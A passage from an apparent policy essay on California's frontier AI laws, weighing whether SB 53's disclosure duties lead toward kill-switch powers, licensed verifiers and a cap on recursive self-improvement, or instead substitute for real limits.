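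These figures measure performance on tests, and a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger. The pace may also change. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Still, the calculation shows why the details of a limit matter. If a statute set a capability threshold in early 2027, companies' models might already have surpassed it when the law took effect, but a power to order a shutdown or cap computing use would not go out of date in the same way.

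### Two fears about disclosure laws

Some opponents of regulation fear that a disclosure law is a first step towards heavier control. Events in California partly support this view. Less than nine months after SB 53's duties began, the governor who had rejected SB 1047 asked for a kill switch, and two months later his administration proposed licensed verifiers and a cap on one kind of research. Opponents also have reason to fear heavier control itself. Officials could mistakenly shut down a model that hospitals or banks depend on, and compulsory testing could entrench the largest companies, which is LeCun's objection to regulation in general. And if companies conclude that every report makes a stricter law more likely, they will have more reason to classify an incident as unreportable.

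It is much less clear that disclosure caused the escalation. The Legislature had passed requirements for audits and a kill switch in 2024, before California had any disclosure law for frontier models, and Wiener noted that his framework from that year was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". The demand for state control also had other sources. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent commission with authority to regulate frontier AI. The summer's incidents would probably have revived these ideas even without SB 53.

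Others fear that disclosure takes the place of limits. They can point out that California enacted reporting duties in 2025 instead of audits, and that two years after the veto it still had no limit in force. But SB 53 did not end the debate over limits, whereas the tobacco label of 1966 arguably ended debate over tobacco rules for a time. There is also little reason to think SB 53 delayed a limit, since Newsom had already vetoed one and showed no sign of accepting another in 2025. The bills now in draft will be a better test of this fear. If legislators negotiate away the shutdown power and the cap on RSI, as they did with the audits planned for 2030, California will get faster incident reports but still have no power to stop a model.
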